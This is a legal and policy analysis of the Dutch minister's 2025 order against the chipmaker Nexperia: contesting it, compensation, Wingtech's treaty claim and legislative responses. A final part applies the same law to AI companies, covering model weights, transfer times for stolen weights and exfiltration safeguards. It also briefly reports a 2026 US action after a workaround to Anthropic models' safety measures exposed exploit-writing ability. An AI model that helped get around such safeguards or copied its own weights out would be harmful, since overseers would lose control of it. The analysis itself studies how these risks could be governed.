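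Suppose, for illustration, that Nexperia is worth $4 billion. If the investor pays $4.04 billion for the new shares, the company is then worth $8.04 billion, and Yuching's 49.75 percent is still worth $4 billion. Wingtech has permanently lost control but has not lost money. If the investor pays only $2 billion for the same shares, the company is worth $6 billion and Yuching's stake just under $3 billion. Wingtech has then lost about a quarter of its investment without its consent, and its charge of expropriation would be hard to dismiss.

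There is a real risk of a low price, because few buyers will pay full value for a company whose owner is suing it, whose former factories compete with it, and whose patents are subject to conflicting court orders. Nexperia also has no obvious use for $4 billion in new money. An investor could more simply buy existing shares, but only Wingtech can agree to sell those.

The officials therefore have good reason to want a deal with Wingtech, whatever powers the court has given them. They would also need its cooperation for the Chinese half of the plan, because to hand over the Chinese companies, Nexperia would have to transfer shares that the Dongguan court has frozen at Wingtech's request.

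## Challenging the order, claiming compensation and changing the law

No court appears to have ruled on whether Karremans's order was lawful, and there is no public sign that Nexperia or Wingtech contested it under Dutch administrative law. Wingtech has instead threatened the Dutch state with an arbitration claim of about $8 billion under an investment treaty. Parliament questioned Karremans at length, but only after he had suspended the order.

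### How a company can contest an order

In his letter of 14 October 2025, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs told parliament, Karremans wrote that all interested parties were free to object. He was referring to the ordinary procedure against Dutch government decisions:

- The company objects to the minister within six weeks. The minister must then reconsider the whole decision, including whether it was wise.
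- If the minister upholds the order, the company can appeal to an administrative court, which decides whether the order is lawful.
- Once it has objected, the company can ask a judge for interim relief if it cannot reasonably wait.

The order stays in force during a challenge unless the minister or a judge suspends it. Because the order lasts only a year, interim relief is the most important step. Nexperia received the order on 30 September 2025, so it had until 11 November to object. With an advisory committee and the usual extension, the minister could have taken until mid-March 2026 to respond. A court judgment would probably have come after the order expired.

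The court would also have had to deal with the secret evidence against Zhang. Dutch law lets a minister ask that only the judges see certain documents. If the court agrees, it can base its ruling on them only with the other side's consent. A company that consents cannot answer evidence it has not seen, but the court may hold a refusal against it.

Nexperia was the obvious party to object because Karremans had addressed the order to it. But within two days the managers who had petitioned against Zhang were running the company, and they had little reason to fight an order that protected them from dismissal.

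Wingtech had plenty of reason to challenge the order, but a court might have refused to hear its case. Dutch administrative courts often hold that a shareholder's interest derives from the company's, so only the company can object. Wingtech could have replied that Nexperia's new managers no longer represented its interests. That seems a strong argument, since otherwise nobody who wanted to contest the order could have done so.

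Objections to a minister are not public, so Wingtech may have filed one without announcing it. A challenge could still serve a purpose after the suspension. *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action*, by the American law firm Orrick, noted in June 2026 that the minister had suspended the order without revoking it. Karremans wrote in his answers to Oualhadj that the cabinet was keeping the order in reserve.

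Without a judgment, the order has little value as a legal precedent. It shows that a minister was willing to use the Act against a large company, but not that a court would let another minister do the same. Disputes over whether the Act covers personnel and how imminent an emergency must be, among other points, remain unresolved. The Enterprise Chamber's rulings do not settle them, because that court was judging how Nexperia was run.

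### Compensation under the Act

The Act entitles rights holders to compensation from the state for losses that an order causes them. Under Article 5 of the original text, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), a government decree sets the method of calculation, and the minister and the holder must agree on a sum if possible. The state must then pay it immediately.

If the minister and the holder cannot agree on the amount, Article 6 requires the minister to give the holder a signed document stating the amounts offered and demanded. The holder then has two months to apply to a special commission, and if it does not, the minister may apply instead. The commission's decision is final. The 1962 amendment, *Wet van 5 juli 1962* (Staatsblad, 1962), did not change either article, but later reforms of Dutch administrative law may well have replaced the commissions with ordinary judges. A company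 claiming today would need to check the procedure before relying on the two-month period.

The usual way to calculate a loss is to compare the company's position with what it would have been without the order. Suppose a company wants to sell a machine abroad for €2 million, but an order blocks the sale for a year and the machine then sells for only €1.5 million. During that year the company spent €100,000 storing and maintaining the machine and earned €200,000 by using it. Its loss is €400,000.

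The state might argue for lower compensation. Rules for the related Requisition Act, published in Staatsblad (1966), reduce compensation if the owner missed a reasonable chance to limit the damage. For example, if a Dutch buyer had offered €1.8 million early on and the minister would have allowed the sale, the company could have avoided €200,000 of the loss. These rules do not govern the Goods Availability Act, but a judge or commission could easily apply the same reasoning.

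Nexperia's direct loss from the order was probably small. The order allowed ordinary business to continue, lasted 50 days in practice, and mainly prevented transfers that would allegedly have harmed Nexperia itself. Most of the damage came from China's export ban and the split with the Chinese plants. Nexperia could argue that the order provoked the ban, but the Dutch state would answer that the Chinese government made its own decision.

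A more basic problem for Wingtech is that the Act compensates those who hold the goods, and Nexperia holds the factories and patents. Wingtech holds shares in Nexperia, which may count as intangible goods, but Karremans said the order did not concern the shares. Carmakers such as Honda suffered some of the largest losses, but their connection to the goods is even weaker. The promise of compensation made the Act seem fair in 1952. It works well for the owner of a warehouse but does little for the owner or customers of a multinational company.

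A different rule applies if the order was unlawful. According to a government memorandum published by the Tweede Kamer, anyone who causes harm by acting unlawfully, including the government, must generally compensate it in full. But Dutch civil courts normally treat a government decision as lawful if the claimant could have challenged it in time and did not. If Wingtech had the right to object and let the deadline pass, it may have lost its best route to damages in the Dutch courts as well.

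### Wingtech's $8 billion treaty claim

The investment treaty between China and the Netherlands offers Wingtech a way around this, because it lets investors from one country bring a claim against the other before international arbitrators. *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure* (Sterling, 2026) reports that Wingtech served notice on the Dutch foreign and economic ministries on 15 October 2025, three days after the order became public. The notice opened a six-month settlement period, which ended in mid-April 2026.

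On 11 May 2026, IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* reported that Wingtech intended to start arbitration for about $8 billion. There is no public sign that it has registered a case since. The arbitration would follow the rules of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank. Courts in the Centre's member countries must generally enforce damages awarded under those rules, so an award would be worth much more to Wingtech in the Netherlands than a judgment from a Dongguan court.

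Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, a legal analysis written after the suspension, examines three grounds for a claim. The most serious is indirect expropriation, in which a state leaves an investor its shares but deprives it of most of the value of owning them, including control. *A Crash Foretold?* finds this claim doubtful because the order had not yet blocked any decision.

That conclusion covers only the order. In international law a country's courts are part of the state, so arbitrators could also consider the Enterprise Chamber's measures, which took away nearly all of Wingtech's votes. The Netherlands would answer that the measures are temporary, that the court heard Wingtech within a week, and that arbitrators rarely hold a state liable for a court ruling unless the proceedings were seriously unfair. This is a good defence, but it weakens the longer Wingtech is without control,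 and it would weaken further if Nexperia issued shares to an outside investor at a low price.

The second ground is the treaty's promise of fair and equitable treatment, which protects an investor's reasonable expectations about the law. Wingtech could argue that nobody buying a maker of simple chips in 2019 would have expected a minister to use a dormant law from 1952. But the law was in force at the time, and investors have to expect some change in what governments consider vital. Wolters Kluwer thinks the order stretched the Act's traditional meaning, but relies partly on the Act's old wording about war, which parliament has since removed from Article 2. Even an incorrect use of the Act would not be enough. An earlier tribunal required something like "a blatant disregard of the applicable law", and according to the analysis, Karremans's order was probably not that bad.

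The third ground is the right to transfer capital freely. Nexperia needed permission for important changes, which could have stopped it from sending assets to its owner. The order mainly targeted machines and intellectual property rather than ordinary payments such as dividends. But the treaty defines investments broadly, and a tribunal in a case against Pakistan applied a similar clause to ships the government had detained. Wingtech would still need to show that the order blocked a transfer it was entitled to make, and moving Nexperia's assets to Zhang's own company would be a poor example.

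The treaty has no national security exception. The Netherlands could plead necessity under general international law, but it would have to show that it faced a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and had no other way to avert it. The shortages of late 2025 are fairly good evidence that European industry needs Nexperia's chips. It would be harder to show that there was no other way, since a Dutch court suspended Zhang only a day or two after the order. Karremans would say that he could not have known the court would do so.

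Steffen Hindelang, a law professor whom Sterling interviewed, thought the intervention gave Wingtech enough grounds to go to arbitration, but he would not predict the result. He expected the Dutch state to argue that it had acted legally and had not reduced Nexperia's value. In his view, any state intervention in a company affects its value and raises doubts about whether the owner can sell it.

### Is the claim worth $8 billion?

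DutchNews' *Wingtech demands €6.8b compensation for Nexperia intervention* (2026) puts Wingtech's treaty claim at €6.8 billion. According to the article, Wingtech blames the intervention for damage to its supply chains, about $1 billion in losses, trouble with its auditors and the threat to its stock exchange listing. The treaty claim is separate from the CNY 8 billion (about $1.2 billion) that Wingtech is seeking from Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan.

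A claim of $8 billion is almost four times Nexperia's annual revenue, 24 times its 2024 profit of $331 million, and nearly twice the roughly $4.5 billion that Wingtech paid for the company. A business can become more valuable after a takeover, so compensation could exceed the purchase price. But Wingtech still owns Nexperia, so arbitrators would have to deduct the current value of its shares. For example, if Nexperia was worth $6 billion before the intervention and is worth $3 billion now, Wingtech would have lost $3 billion, and the Dutch state may not have caused all of that loss.

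The claim may also include some losses twice. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that the $8 billion covers damage to Wingtech and its investors. When a company loses money, its shares usually fall, so the investors' loss largely duplicates the company's. Techzine also reports that legal experts consider full compensation unlikely, which seems right. A smaller award is possible, particularly if Wingtech permanently loses control of Nexperia.

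The claim is also useful to Wingtech in negotiations. Even a 10 percent chance of winning half the sum would be worth $400 million on average, before legal costs. The Dutch government therefore has a financial reason to want Nexperia and its owner to settle, though pressing them to do so would be awkward while it insists that the court case is independent.

### Parliament's scrutiny

Parliament debated the order on 4 December 2025, 65 days after it was issued and 15 days after it was suspended. The October election explains some of the delay, but parliament had no opportunity to debate the order publicly while it was in force. This is a serious weakness because the Act gives parliament no vote on an order and relies on the minister to account for it afterwards.

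The MPs Kouwenhouven and Saris (2025) had already submitted questions on 24 October, in *Vragen van de leden Kouwenhouven en Saris*. They asked whether the cabinet had listed possible Chinese countermeasures beforehand, including measures against other Dutch companies with large interests in China. They also asked when the government had last evaluated the Act and what the order meant for other multinationals in the Netherlands.

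In the Tweede Kamer debate, Dassen asked why MPs had heard nothing until 14 October although China had acted on 4 October. Karremans cited commercial confidentiality. On China's retaliation, he said officials had thought other reactions more likely.

Few of the MPs who criticised Karremans opposed the intervention. Dassen said he understood the need for it but thought the government had already failed by the time it had to use the Act, after nearly two years of talks and an American warning in June. Martens-America, from Karremans's party, the VVD, compared consulting the rest of Europe to asking a neighbourhood chat group for permission while your house is on fire. Dassen replied that the decision had set all of European industry on fire, and that the minister could simply have phoned his colleagues.

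Martens-America's comparison works only for the days before the order, when a leak could have warned Zhang. Dassen's stronger point is about the years before September 2025, when secrecy did not prevent anyone from preparing better legislation or agreeing on a European response.

Oualhadj asked what the intervention had cost the Dutch economy. In his written answers of 19 December, Karremans said that losing the production capacity would have been very harmful, but he gave no figure. When she asked what agreements EU countries had made to prevent similar shortages, he defended his order and named none. He did explain that the government considers a dependence risky when the product is crucial to a public interest and the risk of an interrupted supply is high. This test is useful for deciding which companies to watch, but it does not specify when a minister should give one of them an order.

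Karremans also promised a thorough evaluation once the case had reached "calmer waters". None appears to have followed, and because courts were still issuing new rulings in November 2026, the government could postpone it for years. The government has good reasons not to publish everything during a lawsuit, but it could already examine its own preparations without taking a position on Zhang's conduct. For example, it could examine why it had no plan for an export ban and when it should have told the European Commission.

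### Which new laws would have helped?

Most of the relevant legislation was in preparation before September 2025. The promised evaluation is the clearest direct response to Nexperia.

| Measure | Begun before Nexperia? | Stage | Main limit in a similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider Dutch investment screening | Yes | Expected soon in December 2025 | Applies to new investors |
| Dutch defence industry bill | Yes | Public consultation on a draft in 2024 | Covers suppliers vital to the armed forces |
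| Revised EU investment screening | Yes, proposed in January 2024 | Political agreement in December 2025 | Applies to new investors |
| Evaluation of the intervention | No | Promised in December 2025, without a date | Changes nothing by itself |

The Vifo Act requires companies with sensitive technology to report when control changes or an investor acquires significant influence. In December 2025, Taylor Wessing expected the government to add six categories of technology soon, including certain AI technologies. The EU revision would require every member state to screen foreign investments in a common set of sensitive sectors, including semiconductors and AI.

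These rules could stop a future risky takeover, but not prevent an existing owner from moving a company's technology abroad. They could still affect how the Nexperia case is resolved. Taylor Wessing notes that the company is active in a sector the Vifo Act covers, so a new investor with enough influence might need the government's approval.

The defence bill goes much further than the Goods Availability Act because it would let the state demand production. The Dutch government's consultation draft, the *Wet weerbaarheid defensie en veiligheid gerelateerde industrie*, would allow the defence minister to designate companies that are decisive for the armed forces, if the economy minister agrees. A designated company could have to keep production facilities running, develop technology or give military orders priority. Ministers could also make companies hold stocks or use at least two suppliers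 in different regions.

The draft would let a minister appoint a "silent administrator", whose instructions a company's directors and employees must follow without shareholders' approval. The minister could do so only if the new obligations themselves threatened the company's finances or continuity, with serious effects on society. Karremans lacked a power like this at Nexperia, but suspicion that a chief executive was moving assets abroad would not be enough to use it.

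In some respects, the draft is more carefully designed than the Act. It ties designations to a public report on the industry, issued at least every four years, limits them to ten years, and lets the state pay a company's costs plus a reasonable profit. Fines could reach 10 percent of turnover, or about $200 million for a company of Nexperia's size. But ministers could keep a designation secret for security reasons. The law probably would not have covered Nexperia, since most of its chips go into ordinary products and are not on dual-use lists.

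The EU already had two laws for crises like the one in late 2025. The European Chips Act of 2023 lets the EU declare a chip crisis and require some manufacturers, mainly those with special status or public support, to give crucial orders priority. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, also from 2023, lets the EU restrict trade with a country that uses economic pressure to change a European government's policy. The EU used neither power during the shortage. A priority order could not have released chips from Dongguan, and trade restrictions might have prolonged the conflict.

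A review of technology and investment leaving Europe would most closely fit the alleged conduct at Nexperia. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to examine outbound investments in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, but gave them no new power to block any. Wolters Kluwer observed that the Netherlands, by issuing its order, had in effect moved ahead of this European discussion.

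Dassen suggested a different remedy, a "51 percent rule" that would keep majority ownership of strategic companies in domestic hands, as he said China does. Such a rule could have prevented the 2019 takeover. Applying it to companies that foreigners already own would force their owners to sell, and the Netherlands would probably face more treaty claims like Wingtech's.

No proposal to revise the Goods Availability Act itself appears to have been published. The Act therefore remains the minister's main tool against an existing owner who suddenly moves production or technology out of the country, and its conditions are as vague as they were in September 2025.

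## Applying the same steps to an AI company in Europe

No government has used the Goods Availability Act against an AI company, so any account of how that would go is an argument by analogy. Nobody appears to have published a detailed one. *The Netherlands Targets Chip Governance*, from the research firm Forrester, comes closest because it treats Nexperia as a precedent for government intervention over cyber and intellectual property risks. *When the chips are down*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, focuses more on the US-China trade conflict.

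An AI company's most valuable asset is often its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. The company also needs thousands of specialised chips, which have to be moved physically. The Act suits the chips much better than the weights. It is also a poor legal basis for stopping a company from building something dangerous.

### Are weights and computing equipment goods?

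The Act applies most easily to an AI company's computing equipment, because it covers both movable things, such as chips and servers, and immovable ones, such as data centres. A company that rents servers still counts as a holder because it uses them, so the minister can direct an order to the tenant, the landlord or both.

The Act is harder to apply to model weights. It also covers intangible things, but Dutch lawyers in 1952 used that term mainly for rights, such as a patent or a debt, and a file of numbers is not a right. Today's Civil Code has the same gap. It divides goods into tangible things and property rights, and defines property rights as rights that the holder can transfer, that bring material benefit, or that the holder obtained in exchange for such a benefit (quoted in Staatscourant, 2008). A company may have contractual rights in its weights, but copyright is doubtful because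 a training process rather than a human author produced the numbers.

The Dutch Supreme Court has dealt with a similar problem in criminal law. In 1996 it held that computer data are not a good that someone can embezzle, because copying data does not take them away from the holder. In 2012 it held that virtual objects in the online game RuneScape could be stolen, because the victim no longer had them. These rulings do not decide what the Act means, but copying weights resembles the 1996 case, while moving the only copy abroad, or locking the company out of it, resembles the 2012 one.

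A minister could avoid some of this by applying the order to the drives that hold the weights. Drives are tangible, and the Act lets the minister forbid changes in how a holder uses them. The order would have to name copying data to other places as a forbidden change, because copying a file leaves the drive as it was. Karremans's order also offers some support for treating weights as goods, since his letter of 19 November 2025 for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs counted technology and knowledge among the things he was protecting. A court would probably accept that reading because the drafters wanted the law to be broad, but no court has reviewed even the Nexperia order.

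### Keeping something available, or stopping it

An order must also be necessary to keep goods available in preparation for an emergency. In the Nexperia case, the Dutch government said it wanted to prevent finished and semi-finished products from becoming unavailable.

Suppose Dutch hospitals and banks depend on a cluster of AI servers, and the owner plans to ship them to another continent. Forbidding the move would be close to what the drafters had in mind, because the customers would lose capacity that could take months to replace. The minister would still need to explain how the loss could lead to a serious shortage, which would be difficult if the customers could easily rent servers elsewhere.

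Whether an AI model becomes unavailable depends on what happens to the original weights. If the owner removes the only copy of a model that Dutch public services use, the Netherlands has lost it. If someone sends a copy to another country, every customer can keep using the original. The copy may do great harm, for instance if the model is good at breaking into computer systems, but the model has not become unavailable.

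Export controls fit that problem better. EU law treats sending software or technology out of the EU electronically as an export. It also lets a member state, on public security grounds, require a licence for civilian items that have possible military uses but are not on the EU's common list. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 for some of ASML's chipmaking machines. A licence requirement for weights would not cover sending them from Amsterdam to Helsinki, which is not an export, and it would not stop a dangerous model from doing damage inside the country.

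The Act's wording might allow the minister to halt the development of such a model. An order can forbid a holder to use up or process a good without permission, and the Dutch verb for processing, *verwerken*, is also the everyday word for processing data. Read literally, a ban on processing would stop a training run. The minister could also forbid changes in how servers are used, which would prevent a company from switching a cluster from answering customers' questions to training a new model.

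The Act's purpose makes this a weak argument. The drafters wanted to prevent people from using up supplies before a war. A training run doesn't use up chips or data, so stopping it early conserves little except electricity. Dutch administrative law forbids authorities from using a power for any purpose other than the one for which parliament granted it.

A government lawyer might reply that a dangerous model could shut down the power grid, so stopping it keeps other goods available. Article 2 leaves a little room for this argument, because it does not expressly require the goods under the order to be the same as those the minister wants to keep available. But in the Tweede Kamer's 1952 *Memorie van Toelichting*, the government wrote of keeping "the goods" available, which most naturally means the goods in the order. The argument would also turn the Act into a general safety law, since almost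 anything dangerous can destroy goods.

Two other laws come closer to a power to halt an AI company's work. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it mainly covers models on the market rather than training runs still under way. The Dutch Requisition Act would let ministers claim the ownership or use of things for the state, under the text in Staatsblad's *Invoeringswet Coördinatiewet uitzonderingstoestanden* (1996). The state could then take a company's servers and turn them off, but the cabinet would first have to activate this power by royal decree, as with most Dutch emergency powers.

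According to Staatsblad, the examination power in the 1962 amendment can be used only to help the minister prepare or enforce an availability order. Officials could probably use it to check whether a model would run on Dutch emergency servers, but it is much less clear that they could use it to test whether the model helps people make weapons.

### A Dutch cloud company with data centres abroad

A Dutch minister could issue an order to a company such as Nebius Group, which rents out computing capacity for AI. Nebius was the Dutch parent of the Russian search company Yandex until it sold the Russian business in 2024. Its head office is at Schiphol, and its shares trade on Nasdaq in New York. Nothing suggests that it has done anything to justify an order.

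Most of Nebius's data centres are outside the Netherlands. The only one it owned and operated throughout 2025 is in Mäntsälä, Finland. In March 2026 Nebius announced that it had expanded this site to 75 megawatts and would build a 310-megawatt one in Lappeenranta, also in Finland. Together the two sites would supply about an eighth of the 3 gigawatts the company wanted under contract by the end of 2026.

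If the chief executive of a company like this began moving servers and contracts to a private firm outside the EU, the minister would serve the order on the Dutch head office, as Karremans did in Nijmegen, and rely on that office to instruct the subsidiaries. The order would freeze the location and ownership of the servers and of the company's own software.

Customers make this more complicated than it was at Nexperia. Their models and data are on the same servers as the company's own, so a ban on copying anything out would prevent them from moving to another provider. The minister would have to exempt customers' data, and somebody would have to separate it from the company's. Contracts may also run through subsidiaries. Nebius made its March 2026 agreement with Meta through Nebius, Inc., according to its *Report of Foreign Private Issuer* (2026).

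Dutch supervisors could inspect contracts and asset registers at Schiphol, but they would need Finland's help to enter a Finnish data centre. Once inside, they could check the servers fairly easily by counting racks and reading the electricity meter. If each AI chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a 75-megawatt site holds around 50,000 chips, and removing a third of them would cut the site's consumption by 25 megawatts.

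A company court could add a lot here, because the Enterprise Chamber can suspend directors of listed as well as private Dutch companies. A listed company also has outside shareholders who might petition if the managers did not. At Nexperia, the only shareholder sided with the chief executive.

The court's ruling would also have more force in Finland than the minister's order. EU countries must generally enforce each other's civil judgments, though temporary measures have to meet extra conditions. These rules exclude administrative decisions, so Finnish authorities could choose whether to help the minister. The Dutch approach to Nexperia would be more likely to work in this case than in the other two.

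### An American laboratory's Dutch subsidiary

Suppose an American AI laboratory has a subsidiary in Amsterdam. The subsidiary sells subscriptions, employs some researchers and rents nearby servers so that European customers get faster answers.

The minister can easily serve an order on the subsidiary, but it would freeze little beyond the rented servers and any model weights on them. Nexperia's Dutch holding company could instruct the foreign factories because it was above them in the group. This subsidiary is at the bottom of its group, so its managers cannot instruct anyone in San Francisco.

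Even those weights may be useless to the Dutch state. A laboratory can encrypt them and keep the key in the United States, so the servers can run the model only while the parent company permits it. If the parent withdrew the key, the supervisors would still have the weights, but nobody in the Netherlands could decrypt them.

The minister also could not order the laboratory to keep the model running. The government excluded compulsory processing in 1952, and answering a customer's question is a service, not a good. Hospitals might therefore lose access to the model even if the Act kept the servers in Amsterdam.

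Compliance would also be hard to check. Supervisors can demand documents from the European subsidiary, but the records of who copied which weights may be in California and inaccessible to the subsidiary's staff.

The Enterprise Chamber could suspend the subsidiary's directors and put its shares under an administrator, who would then control a sales office, some leases and the contracts of researchers who could resign. This would be worth doing if the subsidiary had developed a model itself and still held the only copies of its weights and keys, for example because it was a Dutch start-up that the Americans had recently bought. The new screening rules for AI could cover such a purchase beforehand, but not what an existing owner did later.

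### A foreign customer's training run in a Dutch data centre

In the last case, a foreign company with no Dutch office rents 10,000 AI chips in a data centre in North Holland and trains a model on them for three months. Dutch officials receive a warning about the model halfway through.

The minister could address an order to both the customer and the data centre's operator. The operator is the better choice, because an order can require a holder not to let others make changes. If the minister could not deliver an order to the customer, the original Act provides for the minister to give the document to the mayor of the municipality where the goods are, who must keep it within the municipality, according to Staatsblad. This procedure suits an absent owner's warehouse and would still work for a rack of servers, but a customer in another country would be unlikely to hear about the order in time.

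The order could freeze the servers and the checkpoints, which are saved versions of the partly trained model. Keeping them in the Netherlands is a plausible use of the Act if the country needs them. Stopping the training run would require a ban on processing, which would raise the problems of purpose described earlier.

A data centre operator can see how much power a customer uses and how much data leaves the building, but normally not what the customer is computing. For example, it could report that 10,000 chips were running at full load and that two terabytes had gone abroad overnight. Customers usually encrypt both model weights and ordinary backups, so the operator could not easily tell which had been sent.

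However, the operator can enforce an order more directly than anyone could at Nexperia, by disconnecting a cable. If the operator refused, the ministry could disconnect the cable, and the operator's staff would have to help.

Stopping the run could be expensive. At an assumed rent of €2 per chip per hour, 10,000 chips cost €480,000 a day. A 50-day halt, as long as the Nexperia order lasted, would waste €24 million in rent. The Act would entitle the customer to compensation for losses caused by an order halting the run.

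The Enterprise Chamber could add almost nothing, because it has no power to investigate a foreign customer, and an operator does not mismanage its company by renting servers to someone the government distrusts. The state could ask an ordinary civil court for an urgent injunction against the customer, but it would have to show that the customer was acting unlawfully, and training a worrying model may be legal.

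### Serving a paper order on a digital company

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second, so it would send the model in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Real connections are often slower, but even at half speed the transfer would take about 27 minutes.

| What someone moves | Approximate time |
|---|---|
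| One terabyte of weights over a 100-gigabit link | 80 seconds |
| One terabyte over a 10-gigabit link | 13 minutes |
| One terabyte over a link limited to 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| A truckload of servers to a neighbouring country | A day or two |
| A chip factory | Months |

Karremans issued the order twelve days after the first report. In that time, a single 10-gigabit link could carry about 1,300 such models. The Enterprise Chamber took only hours to suspend Zhang, but that would also have been too slow to stop a model from being transferred.

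Delivering the order would itself be risky. Someone with access to the model's weights could copy them while the company's lawyers were still reading it, whereas Zhang could not have moved a factory that quickly. The minister would therefore want officials in the data centre, ready to disconnect it, when a colleague delivered the order at head office. The Act seems to allow this, since an order can require the holder of a good to let the minister change it.

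It would be better to slow down copying long before any crisis. Under the same power, a minister could order a company to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold its weights. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced such limits for its own weights in 2025. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need nine days to take a terabyte, which would give supervisors a fair chance of noticing. The limit would affect customers much less, because a text answer takes up only a few kilobytes and the same link could carry a few hundred answers a second. The order would be harder to defend legally, because the minister would have to justify it before there was any sign of a transfer.

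An order that comes after a model has been stolen cannot repair the damage either. If a court orders someone to return a machine, officials can check that it has arrived, but they can never be sure that someone has deleted every copy of a file. MPs raised the same problem about Nexperia's production know-how, though a production recipe still requires a factory, while a stolen model works immediately.

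An order that keeps the chips in place could still be useful after the weights have been copied elsewhere, because the copies lose value as better models appear and serving a large model to many users takes a lot of chips.

### Who would take the place of Nexperia's managers?

Karremans's main answer to doubts about his order was that Zhang needed other people to carry out his plans. Moving factory machines takes customs papers and the help of engineers and drivers, any of whom can refuse or call the ministry. At an AI company, however, one administrator with the right password may be enough to copy a model's weights.

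An order for an AI company would have to rely on whoever controls access to the weights, such as security engineers, the data centre's operator or a separate company that keeps the keys. If the software required two people to approve every copy, one disloyal executive could no longer copy the weights alone. Supervisors would also need to read network logs. The Staatscourant note on the ministry's supervisors mentions experience with investment screening and sanctions, which does not teach anyone to read those logs.

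Staff might also side with the chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. If the Enterprise Chamber suspended a popular founder, the company could keep its servers and model weights but lose most of the people who knew how to improve the model. The Dutch state was lucky that Nexperia's senior managers wanted their chief executive gone.

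### Who could retaliate, and with what?

China retaliated over Nexperia because it controlled the last stage of production. In AI, the United States has the most comparable position. Most of the cloud services and many of the models that European organisations use are American, and so are the companies that design the leading AI chips. Dutch data protection officials have warned that depending on foreign technology providers threatens national sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Netherlands safeguards economic security through Nexperia intervention*.

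Withdrawing access to models would be the fastest response. Carmakers had a few weeks' stock of Nexperia chips, but customers can't stockpile the output of a model that runs on someone else's servers, so they would notice the same day. They could also recover faster, because a company can often switch to another model in days or weeks, whereas a car supplier needs months to approve a different transistor. Models whose weights anyone can download are the nearest thing to a stock, since nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on a Dutch server.

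Losing cloud services would be worse, because an organisation also keeps its records and software there. Moving them to another provider can take a year or more, so a sudden cut-off would leave no time to do it.

A ban on selling AI chips would have a gradual effect, because chips already installed would keep running. A cloud company partway through building a 310-megawatt data centre would be harmed within months, but a hospital might not notice any effect for years.

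China could respond too if the company or customer were Chinese. It might again restrict exports of simple chips, or of the metals and magnets that European industry buys from it. The laboratory could also retaliate on its own by leaving the Dutch market.

None of this is certain, because American companies would lose European revenue and the Netherlands could use ASML's machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips, as leverage. But Karremans's officials also had sensible reasons to think a Chinese export ban was unlikely. A minister considering an order against an AI company should at least know beforehand which hospitals, banks and public services would immediately lose services they use.

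### How Washington took two models offline in June 2026

The United States has already shown how quickly a government can act against an AI company within its reach. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that an American company had told officials about a way around the models' safety measures. This workaround reportedly gave users access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

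Anthropic considered the flaws minor and common to other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but it complied the same day. It could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. At Washington's request, OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

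| | Dutch order to Nexperia | American letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep production and knowledge in Europe | Keep a capability away from foreigners |
| Consultation beforehand | Prime minister and several other ministers | No review by other departments |
| Immediate effect | Factories kept working | Both models went offline worldwide |
| Time in force | 50 days | 18 days |
| Challenge in court | None known | Lawsuit by a customer |

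The letter's legal basis was at least as debatable as Karremans's. It relied partly on a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. There was some reason to fear this, and *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes the same concern. But the letter covered every foreigner. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department this power.

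According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the measure and did not need to. The customer who sued, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, argues that the Commerce Department exceeded its authority. The controls ended so soon that the case may never produce a useful ruling.

The American measure worked faster than the Dutch one because Anthropic's managers, its weights and the controls for its service were all within the US government's reach, and switching off a service doesn't require moving physical goods. Restoring the service was just as easy, whereas Nexperia's Chinese plants remained cut off from the rest of the company after Karremans suspended his order.

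The measure was also blunt. Although it targeted foreigners, Americans lost the models too, and European customers lost them without any European government having a say. If the Dutch minister had ordered a local subsidiary to keep Fable 5 available that week, its Dutch employees would have been among the foreigners who needed a licence. They would probably have obeyed the US government, much as the workers in Dongguan followed the managers who paid them.

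The letter did not affect the weights, which stayed with Anthropic. It shows that a government can quickly end public access to a model, but not that it can stop a company from training one or recover a copy that has already left the company.

### Is Nexperia a good model for AI?

The best argument for using Nexperia as a model is that AI companies also have boards, bank accounts, leases and holding structures. If the chief executive of a Dutch AI company diverted its money and equipment to a private firm, the transactions would leave much the same paper trail as Zhang's alleged ones. The same two measures could work, with a minister freezing the assets and a court replacing the chief executive. Running even the most advanced model also requires buildings, electricity and chips, which are about as difficult to move as Nexperia's machines. The Dutch mistakes are relevant too, because a government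 should warn its partners and prepare for retaliation whatever the company makes.

The best argument against applying the same steps to an AI company is that Karremans wanted Nexperia to keep operating as usual, which is the problem when a company has a dangerous AI model. His order protected Europe from losing access to goods. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that a harmful capability will exist at all, or that too many people will have it, and a law about keeping goods available does little to help with either.

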